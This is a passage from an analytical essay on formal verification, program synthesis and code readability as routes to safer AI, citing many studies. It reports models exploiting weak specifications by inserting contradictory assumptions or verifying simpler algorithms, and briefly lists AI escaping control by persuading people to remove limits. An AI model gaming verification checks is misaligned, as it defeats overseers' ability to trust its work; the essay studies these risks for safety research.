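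The competition has included image classifiers with millions of weights, and one with about 138 million, so verification tools can handle more than small networks. But they do this by proving very limited properties. For example, a proof that a network will still classify a particular photo as a cat when each pixel changes slightly does not cover other photos.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software-testing library, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model with a few billion weights is far too large for formal verification tools. He adds that computers round numbers, so a proof that treats a model's arithmetic as exact doesn't apply to the real model.

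Mechanistic interpretability might make proofs about networks shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues studied 151 very small transformers trained to pick out the largest number in a short list. If the list has four numbers from 0 to 63, the simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible lists. Gross and colleagues wrote shorter proofs using what they had learned about how the networks work, for example that attention goes mainly to the larger numbers.

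"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" compared 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy for small transformers. The shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, but they also tended to guarantee a lower accuracy than the network really had. Much of this gap came from small irregularities in the weights that no explanation covered. A proof has to assume that these could all push the answer in the wrong direction, and their combined effect grows as they pass through the network. Large models probably have far more of these irregularities, so I expect the problem to get worse with size.

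### A verified guard for an unverified network

Developers can also leave the network unverified and prove properties of a program that overrules it. One example is the controller in Chaudhuri's survey, which chooses between a network and a simple formula. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) shows how to build such a program automatically.

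The main example is a pendulum that a neural network has to keep upright. The system first searches for a simple program that imitates the network's actions. For one version, it found the formula −12.05η − 5.87ω, where η is the pendulum's angle and ω is how fast the angle is changing. If the pendulum leans right and is still falling that way, the formula gives a strong push to the left.

The system then looks for a function E that proves the formula safe. E must be positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative in every state where the pendulum may start, and never increase while the formula is in control. A pendulum that starts with E at or below zero can then never reach an unsafe state, because E would have to rise above zero on the way. The reasoning is the same as for sorting, with time steps in place of list lengths.

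The network proposes an action every hundredth of a second, and the guard predicts where that action would take the pendulum. If E would still be at or below zero, the guard allows the action. Otherwise it uses the formula, which keeps the pendulum in the safe region. With the angle limited to 30 degrees, the network alone reached an unsafe state 41 times in 1,000 simulated runs. It never did so with the guard, which stepped in for only 414 of five million decisions.

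Zhu and colleagues repeated this on 15 control problems, including a self-driving car and a line of eight cars keeping their distance. The network failed at least once on eight of the problems, and the guard prevented every failure. The guard usually added less than 10% to the running time, though in the hardest case it added 21% and intervened more than 93,000 times.

The guarded network also performed better than the program alone, settling into a steady state faster on all 15 problems. For the self-driving car, it took 146 steps on average, against 514 for the program. Explicit code may therefore be able to constrain AI without the loss of ability that often comes with distilling a network into code.

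The guarantee holds only if the equations describing the pendulum are right. When Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kilograms heavier, the network failed 77 times in 1,000 runs. They built a new guard for the heavier pendulum in about ten minutes, much faster than retraining the network, but somebody had to know that the weight had changed. A guard for a general AI that sends messages or makes investments would have to predict the effects of those actions, and nobody has equations for them.

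### When a valid proof has the wrong specification

Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes what people want to be true, the specification, the program and the real world. A proof shows only that the program meets the specification. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote working code for 92% of the problems but an adequate specification for only 48%. Newer models can prove almost anything in that benchmark, so writing the specification may well be the harder job.

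Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, show that a high verification rate can be misleading. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method that generates Dafny code for short programming exercises. On one set of exercises, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But about 95% of the accepted programs had no condition on their output, so Dafny had checked things like whether they finish, but not whether they give the right answer. Only 1.9% had a condition tied to a separately written specification.

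One system proves that each program meets a formal specification, but between 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. This can happen when the specification is too weak. For a program that should return the largest number in a list, the specification might require only that the answer be zero or more. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would then pass verification.

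Models can also exploit a weak specification or the proof language itself. Zhao and colleagues found models inserting a contradictory assumption, from which any statement follows, or verifying a simpler algorithm than the one requested. Developers can automatically block known tricks like inserting contradictory assumptions, as Bursuc and colleagues did. They also inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

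VeriContest tests a specification by running it on both right and wrong answers, and a good specification must reject all the wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues removed clauses one at a time from some of their hardest specifications and proved that each removal would let unwanted behavior through. But these checks can't reveal a missing clause that nobody has thought of.

A specification may also become too long for anyone to read. The sorting specification takes one sentence, but the specification for reversing digits defines the right answer with a small program about as long as the code it describes. For recognizing a dog in a photo, no one has a better definition than the one a trained network has learned, and proving that the network matches its own definition would not show that it recognizes dogs correctly.

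The same difficulty arises for Tegmark and Omohundro's more ambitious examples. A rule that nobody can fly a plane into a building needs a definition of a building, and a complete one might fill thousands of pages. People could have an AI write it, but they would then have to trust that AI, and the proof was supposed to make such trust unnecessary.

They can often avoid this with a cruder rule. A plane's software could keep it at least 500 meters from every location on a published map, except on an approved landing path. This rule fits on a page, and an engineer can see that it wouldn't protect a building too new to be on the map. It would also forbid some harmless flights. Since Tegmark and Omohundro mainly want to prevent catastrophes, they could accept many unnecessary refusals.

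### When the model doesn't match the world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and will not provide strong guarantees about the physical world in the near future. Engineers used formal verification on software for the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. They proved that the code was free of certain internal errors, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure to software.

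Dickson considers the most worrying AI threats much harder to model than a landing. He thinks that to prove a new virus harmless, researchers would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need detailed measurements of the body to start from. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

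A correct proof about a machine might not describe the machine in use. Someone would have to inspect the hardware repeatedly for defects and secret changes. A user talking to a chatbot over the internet can't check that the company is running the program it proved safe.

A reader's comment published with Dickson's essay objects that the proposals are often narrower than he describes. Dalrymple and colleagues do want an upper limit on the risk from a given sequence, which fits his description fairly well. But Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest a synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. This needs only a list of pathogens and a way to compare sequences, so the argument about simulating bodies doesn't apply to it.

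The essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* makes a similar case with a fuller example. It proposes starting with a verified operating-system kernel and sensors with known failure rates. Simple verified code would then restrict the neural network that drives the car, much like the guard on the pendulum.

The network would have to obey Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules about what a car must do to avoid causing a crash. One rule sets a minimum distance from the car in front. In a simplified version, this is the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, plus its braking distance, minus the front car's braking distance. For two cars traveling at 20 m/s, where the rear car reacts in one second and brakes at 5 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the minimum is 20 + 40 − 25 = 35 meters.

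The proof shows that the car will not hit the one in front if these numbers are right. If worn tires reduce its braking to 2.5 m/s², it needs 75 meters, and the verified program will cause a crash while still meeting its specification. Engineers can manage this problem by measuring tires and choosing pessimistic numbers, but it is much harder to find a pessimistic number for how people will respond to an argument.

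The rules also define safety as not causing a crash, so the proof would remain valid even if a drunk driver hit the car. The essay argues that this is the right standard because people don't blame a careful driver for being hit. That seems reasonable for cars, but avoiding blame isn't enough when a single failure could kill millions of people.

### Which harms have a formal definition

Whether a proof can prevent a harm depends first on whether somebody can state that harm precisely. The examples so far fall along a range:

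| Harm | What people can specify today | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A program corrupts another's memory | It never writes outside its own memory | Hardware faults |
| An intruder gets into a computer | Nobody gets in without valid credentials | Stolen or borrowed passwords |
| A car hits the one in front | It keeps a calculated minimum distance | Wrong measurements, other drivers' mistakes |
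| A lab makes a dangerous virus | The machine refuses sequences close to those on a list | Dangerous sequences that nobody has listed |
| A chatbot helps someone make a weapon | Crude limits, such as banned topics | Help that looks like ordinary science |
| A chatbot misleads voters | No agreed definition | Almost everything |
| An AI escapes human control | Limits on its access, and a working off switch | Persuading people to remove the limits |

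Explicit code has a clear advantage for the harms at the top. A language model can now write a small program and often a proof of it too, while proofs about a large network are not yet feasible. Running a network inside software that has such a proof can still help.

Synthesized programs largely lose their verification advantage over neural networks when a harm is hard to define formally. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody presents it out of context, so a definition of misinformation would have to cover what the audience already believes. A synthesized program that chose photographs for a news site would be easier to read than a network, but its developers would have no formal statement to prove about whether it misleads anyone. For such harms, the safety case for synthesized programs depends on people being able to read the code and notice the problem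 themselves.

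## Whether machine-written programs stay readable as they grow

When nobody can define a harm formally, a person has to notice it by reading the code. The reader may want to predict the program's output for a particular input, find a fault, or change the program without breaking something else. The same program can make one of these tasks easy and the others hard. Anyone can look up a product in a table of a thousand prices, but nobody can tell from the table alone that one of the prices is wrong. A programmer may find the right place in a shop's checkout code to add a discount without knowing that the refund code, in another file, always returns the full price.

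### Predicting an output

Anyone who knows a programming language's basic operations can in principle work through a program step by step, and Chaudhuri gives this as a main reason to represent learned models as code. One example is his program for labeling mouse behavior. It first calculates 0.0217d − 0.2785, where d is the distance between two mice. If the result is positive, it uses the mice's accelerations to determine whether they are sniffing. Otherwise it calculates 1.822 − 0.2143d and labels them as sniffing if that is positive.

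The first result is positive when d is more than about 12.8, and the second when d is less than about 8.5. If the mice are 10 units apart, the program therefore answers no, whatever their accelerations. Chaudhuri's plain-language summary (close together or, failing that, similar accelerations) omits this gap, so a reader who relied on it would sometimes predict the wrong answer. Readers can avoid the mistake by doing the arithmetic, but few would do it for a thousand such lines.

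In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), Nguyen and colleagues showed 50 computer science undergraduates Python or JavaScript functions, each with an input, and asked for the exact output. The researchers had scrambled some of the functions to make them harder to follow. This tests readability directly, but the functions had fewer than 15 lines and came from a standard benchmark, not from a program search.

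Two studies of synthesized programs that control an agent assessed readability without human readers, which costs less. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) uses measurable proxies for how easily a person could work through a program. It reports conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, and finds that no type of program offers the best balance of readability and performance on every task. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) has language models judge 20 synthesized programs and 10 human-written ones for a strategy game. Both methods are useful only to the extent that they match human judgment, and a language model that handles tangled code well could rate a program as readable when no person could follow it.

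### Finding a fault

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers look for faults in short Java programs without running the code. The programs did tasks such as turning exam percentages into grades and calculating invoices. Each participant wrote one program by hand and another with a language model's help, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted faults, such as a plus sign changed to a minus or a number that was off by one.

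| | Own code | Code written with a language model | Code they had never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of marked places that were not faults | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Someone auditing a synthesized program is in the same position as the participants in the last column. A language model had written two of the three unseen programs, and the third came from a widely used Java library. Participants missed a third of the faults in these programs, even though each program was a single method, its description was on the screen, and they knew it contained faults. An auditor usually doesn't know whether a program contains any.

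Memory explains much of the difference. Participants said they recognized 59% of the faults they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the code written with a language model. The experiment therefore shows more about unfamiliar code than about machine-written code. Reading a stranger's hand-written program might be just as hard, but Oertel and colleagues didn't test that.

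Using the model also saved participants about ten minutes of programming per task, far more than the half minute they lost when looking for faults. But ten admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially. That may be a reasonable trade-off for programs this small, but several participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with the size of the task.

Oertel and colleagues also summarize experiments that used quizzes to measure understanding. In one, 54 students built a website, and those who used a coding agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. In another, 52 developers learned an unfamiliar Python library, and those with AI assistance scored lower afterward. A third, with 21 participants, found no major difference overall. The first result is the most relevant here because an agent, as a program search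 would, writes larger pieces of a program without the user's involvement.

### Changing a program

The most direct evidence on editing synthesized programs comes from an old and very small study. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021), Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues synthesized programs for a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. They then asked people with only a basic understanding of programming (the acknowledgments thank three participants) to improve programs that had done poorly on three tasks. Three edits raised the average score by 97%, and five raised it by 125%, enough to take a program from 0.4 to 0.9 out of 1.

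Nobody could improve a neural network by editing three of its weights in this way, so the result favors code. But the language had only five actions and five things the robot could sense, and the programs used to train the system averaged about 18 words and symbols. An improved score also shows only that an edit helped with the task the person was working on, and a program that short has little else to break.

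For larger programs written with AI, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble maintaining code that others had written with AI help than code written without it. This is encouraging, but a human co-wrote the code in that experiment and could keep it in order.

### Why search tends to produce unreadable code

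A search that prefers short programs can choose a formula whose purpose is hard to see. Zhang and colleagues extracted the rule x + y − 2xy from a network, and most readers would need a moment to realize that it checks whether two bits differ. A search that rewards only high scores can instead produce long programs with little structure. When Trivedi and colleagues tried a simpler method that wrote programs directly for reward, it rarely used loops or conditions. It tended to write long sequences of individual moves, which earned some reward early on but hid any pattern in what the robot was doing.

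Search also has no reason to give its functions meaningful names. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, show what this looks like in a library for editing text. One learned function had the name fn_43 and this definition:

`(λ (λ (λ (flatten (map (λ (if (match $1 $0) $2 $0)) (split empty_string $2))))))`

Each λ introduces an input, and the numbered symbols count backward from wherever they appear. $0 is the most recent input, $1 the one before it, and so on. The final $2 therefore means the text to edit, but the earlier $2 means the replacement, because another λ comes in between. A patient reader can eventually work out that the function splits a text into characters, swaps every character that matches a pattern for the replacement, and joins the pieces together again. With ordinary names, the same function is easy to follow:

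`replace(text, replacement, pattern)`: go through the text one character at a time, and put in the replacement wherever a character matches the pattern.

The problem gets worse because learned functions call other learned functions. In the same library, a function for replacing consonants is built from three other learned functions, including fn_42, which lists the five vowels. To understand DreamCoder's sorting program, a reader has to work through three layers of learned functions. Good names would let her stop at the first layer.

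### Adding names afterward

Grand and colleagues' system, LILO, has a language model name and describe each new function after seeing examples of its use. The model renamed fn_43 to replace_substr and fn_42 to vowel_regex. A program that turns every vowel into an s then changes from fn_43(text, 's', fn_42) to replace_substr(text, 's', vowel_regex), whose purpose a non-programmer could probably guess.

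Grand and colleagues measured how the names affected the language model that wrote the programs. The table gives the average share of test problems solved over three runs:

| | Text editing | Reasoning about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no library | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
| With a library of unnamed functions | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
| With names and descriptions added | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |
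| Language model plus exhaustive search, no library | 76.6% | 96.4% | 37.8% |
| Full system: named library plus exhaustive search | 77.1% | 96.8% | 49.0% |

The model did worse with a library of unnamed functions than with no library. Naming the functions recovered less than half of the loss in text editing, most of it in scene reasoning, and none of it in drawing. The full system had a clear lead over the same model with search but no library only on drawing, and even that lead is uncertain because the results varied so much between runs.

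The readers in this experiment were OpenAI models that have since been replaced. Grand and colleagues reasonably expect the names to help people too, but they report no test with human readers. Many newer systems use language models to write ordinary Python, with functions named from the start, so unnamed functions are now mainly a problem for program searches in specialized languages.

Newer systems may instead fill their libraries with functions that are never reused, as LEGO-Prover seems to have done. *Library Learning Doesn't* found that only one of the more than 20,000 lemmas LEGO-Prover learned appeared word for word in a second proof. TroVE, which writes Python functions for mathematical problems, ended up with 15 functions, two of which accounted for three successful reuses in 3,201 questions. Those two test whether a number is prime or a perfect square. When the researchers prevented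 TroVE from reusing functions but gave it the same number of attempts, it did better in three of the four subjects they tested.

They caution that the questions may have too little in common for a library to help, so the result doesn't show that such systems can't learn a library. In their 2025 follow-up, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues concluded that the field needed stricter evaluation, including checks on whether systems use what they store.

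Reusing functions reduces how much code a person has to read. If fifty programs call the same function, she can read it once and skip it the other forty-nine times. A function that only one program calls saves her no reading, because putting it in a library only moves part of that program to another file.

### Code now arrives faster than people review it

Readable code offers no protection if nobody reads it. Software companies already have this problem with programs written by language models. A study by He and colleagues examined a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting.

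The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44 a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. This comparison excludes developers with fewer than three active months. AI had written about 90% of the requests. The total number of requests had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

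People reviewed 68% of requests, down from 89%, while automated tools reviewed 84%, up from 19%. Human reviewers left comments on 21% of requests, down from 39%. The typical reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, and handled the extra load mainly by approving more requests without comment.

The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that these measures miss some defects and don't show how hard the code will be to maintain. The measures would also miss the kind of hidden fault that people worry about in advanced AI, because developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem.

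The company had enough engineering time to read its new code. Its codebase grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines between 2024 and 2026. At the 200 lines an hour assumed earlier, reading the extra 2.5 million lines once would take one engineer about six working years, and the company had several hundred engineers to share the work. Reading the lines they rewrote would take more time. But the engineers also had other work to do, and the official target rewarded them for submitting changes.

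Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review, and that contributors with little responsibility for the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. AI-written code may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

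AI companies are in the same position with the code they use to build new models. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who said, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." These are remarks by individuals and may not describe everyone at these companies. But if experts stop reading Python they could understand, making an AI's programs readable won't by itself ensure that anyone checks them.

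### Having a model explain the code

Instead of reading a program, developers can ask a language model what it does. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff now have no real choice but to use a second copy of a model to read the first copy's output.

Grand and colleagues found mistakes in the descriptions that LILO's language model wrote for its drawing functions. In one, the model wrote that the length of a line doubled at each step, when it stayed the same. Because the model wrote the descriptions one after another, it sometimes repeated a statement that was correct for one function in the description of another, where it was false.

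The description of fn_43 also contains a mistake. It says the function replaces the first of its two short strings, but the code replaces the second. An engineer who trusted the description and wanted to change every d to a y would call replace_substr('dad', 'd', 'y') and expect 'yay'. The function would look for a y, find none, and return 'dad'.

This mistake is easy to catch because the description makes a definite claim about the output, which anyone can check by running the function once. Broader claims are harder to check. Tests can disprove a model-generated claim that a program never deletes a customer's record, but they can't prove it. An engineer could turn the claim into a formal specification and have an AI prove that the program meets it, but she would still have to confirm that the specification means the same thing as the original claim.

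Omissions from an explanation are harder to check. Suppose a model describes a function as calculating the cost of shipping a parcel, but the function also sends the customer's address to an outside server. The description is true, and the function would pass every test of the cost. Any explanation much shorter than the code has to leave something out, as Chaudhuri's summary of the mouse program does, and the reader can't tell whether the missing part matters. A second model might catch the omission, but if it resembles the first, it may well miss the same things. In this example, running the function in a language with no instruction for using the network would be a better protection than any explanation.

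Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors test whether people at AI companies understand their own work. The auditors would pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The staff could use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers. If they couldn't explain the work, the company would have to stop releasing anything that depended on it until they could.

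The auditors could work from a sample. If the responsible staff failed to understand a quarter of all projects, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such project. If they failed to understand only 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues say that no published safety regime for the most advanced AI has such a requirement, so there is no evidence yet on how well it works. The audits would reveal staff who had relied on an explanation without understanding the code. They would be less useful if the auditors had prepared with the same faulty explanation, although the proposal requires auditors to understand the work themselves.

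### What study would settle the question

None of these experiments measures how readability changes as a synthesized program grows. A good study would use programs that do the same job at perhaps 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 lines. At each size, it would compare a version written by people, one produced by a search, and the same search result with machine-written names and descriptions. Participants could also examine a neural network of similar ability with the best available interpretability tools.

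The readers should be professional programmers who have never seen the system. *ChatGPT* (2026) describes a suitable setting for testing how well they can change the code. Participants had to make a realistic change to an unfamiliar codebase of 35,000 lines in 227 files, some with ChatGPT and some without. Hidden tests could check whether each change broke anything else.

When readers are asked to predict what a program will do, someone trying to fool them should choose the inputs, since random inputs would rarely fall in a gap like the one in the mouse program. When readers are asked to find faults, the researchers should plant harmful behavior that ordinary tests don't reveal in some programs and leave others clean to count false alarms. Half the readers could also receive a model's explanations, a few of them deliberately wrong, to see whether people notice.

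Such a study would be expensive because it would need many programmers. If each person looked for a single fault, it would take about 180 people per group, at the usual statistical standards, to distinguish a success rate of 80% from one of 67%, which is roughly the gap between the last two columns in the Java experiment. Testing three versions of the code at three sizes would then take more than 1,600 programmers, not counting those who studied the network. Giving each person several programs would reduce the number.

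The most informative comparison would be between programs of different sizes. If readers given ten times as long to examine a program ten times as large found the same share of faults, a company could audit a large system by hiring more readers. If they found a smaller share, the missed faults would probably be in how distant parts of the program interact, and dividing the code among more people would do little to reveal them. If people using interpretability tools found as many faults in the network as others found in the code, readability would no longer be a reason to prefer programs.

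## What the neural network that guides the search still hides

An auditor can learn what a synthesized program does by reading it, but the code doesn't show why the system returned this program instead of another that would have passed the same test. That depends partly on the order in which the system tried candidates. The guide determines that order, and it is usually a neural network whose weights nobody can read.

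### Why search needs a guide

Suppose a language has 10 building blocks and the program that solves a task has 12 steps. If any block can go at any step, there are 10¹² possible programs of that length. A computer that tests a million programs a second would need about 12 days to try them all. For a program of 20 steps, it would need about three million years.

If a guide gives the correct block a probability of one half at each step, the whole program has a probability of (1/2)¹², or 1/4,096. The probabilities of all programs add up to at most 1, so no more than 4,096 programs can be at least as probable as this one. If the system tries programs from most to least probable, it reaches the right one within 4,096 candidates, which takes a few thousandths of a second. By the same reasoning, it reaches any program of probability q within 1/q candidates.

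Fijalkow, Lagarde and colleagues (2021) explain in *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search* that trying each program once, from most to least probable, is the fastest method on average if the guide's probabilities are accurate. Drawing programs at random from the guide is slower because the system can draw the same wrong program many times. It takes 1/q draws on average to reach a program of probability q. In one of their examples, where the programs have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, trying them in order takes two attempts on average, but the average for random draws is infinite because the rare programs take so long to appear.

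Most searches build programs one step at a time, so they must also decide which unfinished program to extend. Always extending the most probable one can prevent the search from finding a solution. If an unfinished program has probability 1/2 and only one possible continuation at every later step, its probability never falls, so the search could extend it forever and never reach a solution with probability 1/4. In *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) avoid this by always extending the unfinished program with the lowest ratio of length to probability. They prove that the search then needs at most d/q extensions to reach a solution of length d and probability q, which is about 50,000 in the 12-step example. The idea goes back to Leonid Levin's work in 1973. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies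 the same bound to searches in which a language model proposes steps of reasoning.

A library helps in a different way, by making programs shorter, but it also adds options at each step. Ellis and colleagues describe the difficulty of a search as roughly breadth^depth, where depth is the length of the program and breadth is the number of likely options at each step. If a library lets the system write the 12-step program in six steps but increases the number of blocks from 10 to 20, the search has 20⁶, or 64 million, candidates. A guide that narrows the options to about two per step reduces this to about 2⁶, or 64.

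How much the guide shortens the search depends on its accuracy. If it gives one of the 12 correct steps a probability of 1/1,000, the limit rises from 4,096 candidates to about two million. If it gives that step a probability of zero, the system never tries the correct program. Chaudhuri notes that language models guide searches well when programs follow familiar patterns, but that generating entirely new program structures remains a hard open problem. A general AI's guide would therefore help least with the most unfamiliar tasks.

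### The guide's choice among programs that fit

If several programs would pass the test and the system stops at the first one it finds, the guide determines which one it returns. The table uses the earlier case of a user who wants squares and gives the examples 2→4 and 0→0. It shows two guides with made-up probabilities.

| Candidate | Outputs for 2 and 0 | Passes | Guide A | Guide B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
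| x | 2 and 0 | No | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| x+1 | 3 and 1 | No | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| x+x | 4 and 0 | Yes | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| x·x | 4 and 0 | Yes | 0.08 | 0.12 |

With guide A, the system tries x, then x+1, then x+x. It returns x+x, which turns 3 into 6 when the user wanted 9. With guide B, it returns x·x. The examples, the language and the test are the same, and only the guide's weights differ. If the developers retrained the guide, the same request could produce a different program.

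Fijalkow and colleagues point out that an inaccurate guide only slows their search, which remains sound and complete. But "sound" means only that the program the search returns fits the examples, as x+x does.

The guide can also choose better than a simple rule. FrAngel, an older search tool that writes code using existing software libraries, had returned seven programs that passed every test but didn't do what was intended. *An approach for API synthesis using large language models* (2025) reports that language models wrote correct programs for all seven tasks, and for 43 others that the researchers checked by hand. The models were given each function's name, its input and output types, and a few examples. A name like "square" would show that x·x was intended rather than x+x. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FrAngel because the seven tasks were its known failures. Still, it is a good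 reason to use a guide with this kind of knowledge, even though nobody can fully trace how that knowledge affects the result.

Even a neural network with broad knowledge can choose the wrong program, especially when it has little information besides examples. *CodeARC* (2025) tested whether 18 language models could reproduce 1,114 hidden functions, which they could run on inputs of their choice. One model wrote a program to check whether all the items in a list were different. The program passed the given examples, but it returned an answer for a list with an unusual kind of item, while the hidden function raised an error. The model corrected this on its second attempt. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on 52.7% of the functions. Newer models would probably do better.

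Developers can reduce the guide's influence by separating the search for programs that fit from the ranking of those programs, a distinction made in *DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016). DreamCoder, for example, keeps the five best programs it finds for a task and scores them with an explicit formula based on fit and length. The guide then affects only which programs the system finds before time runs out.

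Chaudhuri describes AlphaCode, a programming-competition system that uses a neural network to generate extra inputs. It groups programs that behave identically on these inputs and keeps one from each group. A similar method could find the inputs that are worth asking the user about.

A proof can limit the guide's influence in NEAR, the method behind Chaudhuri's mouse program. NEAR fills the gaps in an unfinished program with small neural networks, trains them, and uses the resulting error to estimate how well any finished version could do. A network that is large enough and trained well enough can do about as well as any code that might fill the same gap, so the estimate is too pessimistic by at most a small amount ε. The search then returns a program whose combined error and complexity is within ε of the lowest possible. In practice, nobody can be sure that every network trained that well.

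### What a full proof leaves to the guide

A proof checker applies the same test to a program wherever it came from. If a system runs only programs proven to meet a complete specification, the neural network can affect only which correct program the search finds and how soon. If the network guides the search badly enough, the search may find no such program in the time available, and people in a hurry might then be tempted to run an unproven one.

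Which correct program the search picks matters least when the specification allows only one answer for each input, as it does for squaring a number. Even then, the programs can differ in ways the specification doesn't mention. Suppose a program has to accept the right password and reject all others. One version compares the characters in order and stops at the first mismatch. It always gives the right answer, but it takes slightly longer when more of the first characters are right. An attacker who can measure this difference can work out the password one character at a time. For eight lowercase letters, that takes at most 208 guesses, compared with up to about 209 billion without the timing information. A proof that the program always gives the right answer wouldn't reveal this weakness.

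Specifications that allow several answers leave more room for the network to influence the result. Suppose a university uses a verified program to sort applicants by test score, and 40 of them tie for the last ten places. The specification requires that the scores be in order and that nobody be missing or duplicated. It doesn't set the order of applicants with the same score, so nearly 850 million ways of filling the ten places all meet the specification.

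One program might leave tied applicants in the order in which they applied, which favors people who heard about the course early. Another might put those from certain postcodes first. Both would have valid proofs, and the network guiding the search could determine which one the university gets. A reader would probably notice code that mentions postcodes, but she could easily overlook the effect of keeping the original order, because no line of the program mentions it. The university could add a rule that breaks ties by lottery, but only if somebody thought of ties beforehand. Anyone who tampered with a code generator could use the same freedom to favor correct programs that suited them, and every proof would still pass.

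### From 34 functions to whole programs

The neural networks that guided search in early systems were small and had limited influence. Balog and colleagues' DeepCoder writes short programs that process lists of numbers. Its neural network takes five input-output examples and estimates the probability that the solution uses each of 34 functions. In one example, the input is a mixed list of twelve numbers and the output is −12, −20, −32, −36, −68. The output numbers are all negative, divisible by 4 and in descending order, which suggests a program that keeps the negative numbers, multiplies them by 4, sorts them and reverses the result.

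The search first uses only the most probable functions and adds others if it fails. For any task, a person can read all 34 probabilities, though not the weights that produced them. None of the functions can open a file or send a message, so the search can't produce a harmful program even if the network guides it badly.

DreamCoder learns its guide and its library together. Many programs do the same thing in different ways, so Ellis and colleagues train the guide to put all its probability on one of them, ideally the simplest. This keeps the search from trying hundreds of versions of one idea. Training the guide this way is harmless if the versions differ only in how they are written, but it could matter if they also differ in running time or in how they handle ties.

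Later systems use much larger guides. AlphaCode's network trained on public code and then on competition problems, and FunSearch uses language models to direct a search that repeatedly modifies its best programs. *MADIL* (2025) describes systems for ARC puzzles in which a language model writes thousands of candidate programs, for example in Python, and then revises the more promising ones. In such systems, the guide proposes whole programs and the rest of the system mainly tests them. Unlike DeepCoder's functions, Python can delete files and open network connections.

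Some researchers have recently tried instead to make the search call the language model less often. *Narcissus* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026) describes a system that gets a few programs from the model at the start of each task, repairs whatever breaks the rules of the target language, and then searches without calling the model again.

At each step, Narcissus scores a building block by adding three numbers. Suppose the model proposed ten programs, four of which match the program built so far. If three of those four continue with a function that joins two pieces of text, that function gets 0.75. If six of the ten programs use the function anywhere, it gets another 0.6. The third number is a bonus between 1 and 2 that depends on how close the program's size is to that of the proposals. With the full bonus, the function scores 3.35, and a block that no proposal uses still scores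 2.

The system never rules out a block, and Hinnerichs and colleagues argue that wrong proposals can slow the search but can't stop it from finding the solution. However, one of their two search methods keeps only a fixed number of the best candidates at each stage, and they acknowledge that it can lose the solution if the proposals are misleading early on. An auditor could read the ten proposals and recalculate every score. She still wouldn't know why the language model made those proposals, but its influence on the search would be limited to a few pages of code.

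### How much of the ability is in the guide

Readable programs are less reassuring if most of the system's ability lies in a guiding neural network that nobody can read. Researchers can estimate how much the network contributes by removing or weakening it and measuring how much worse the system does.

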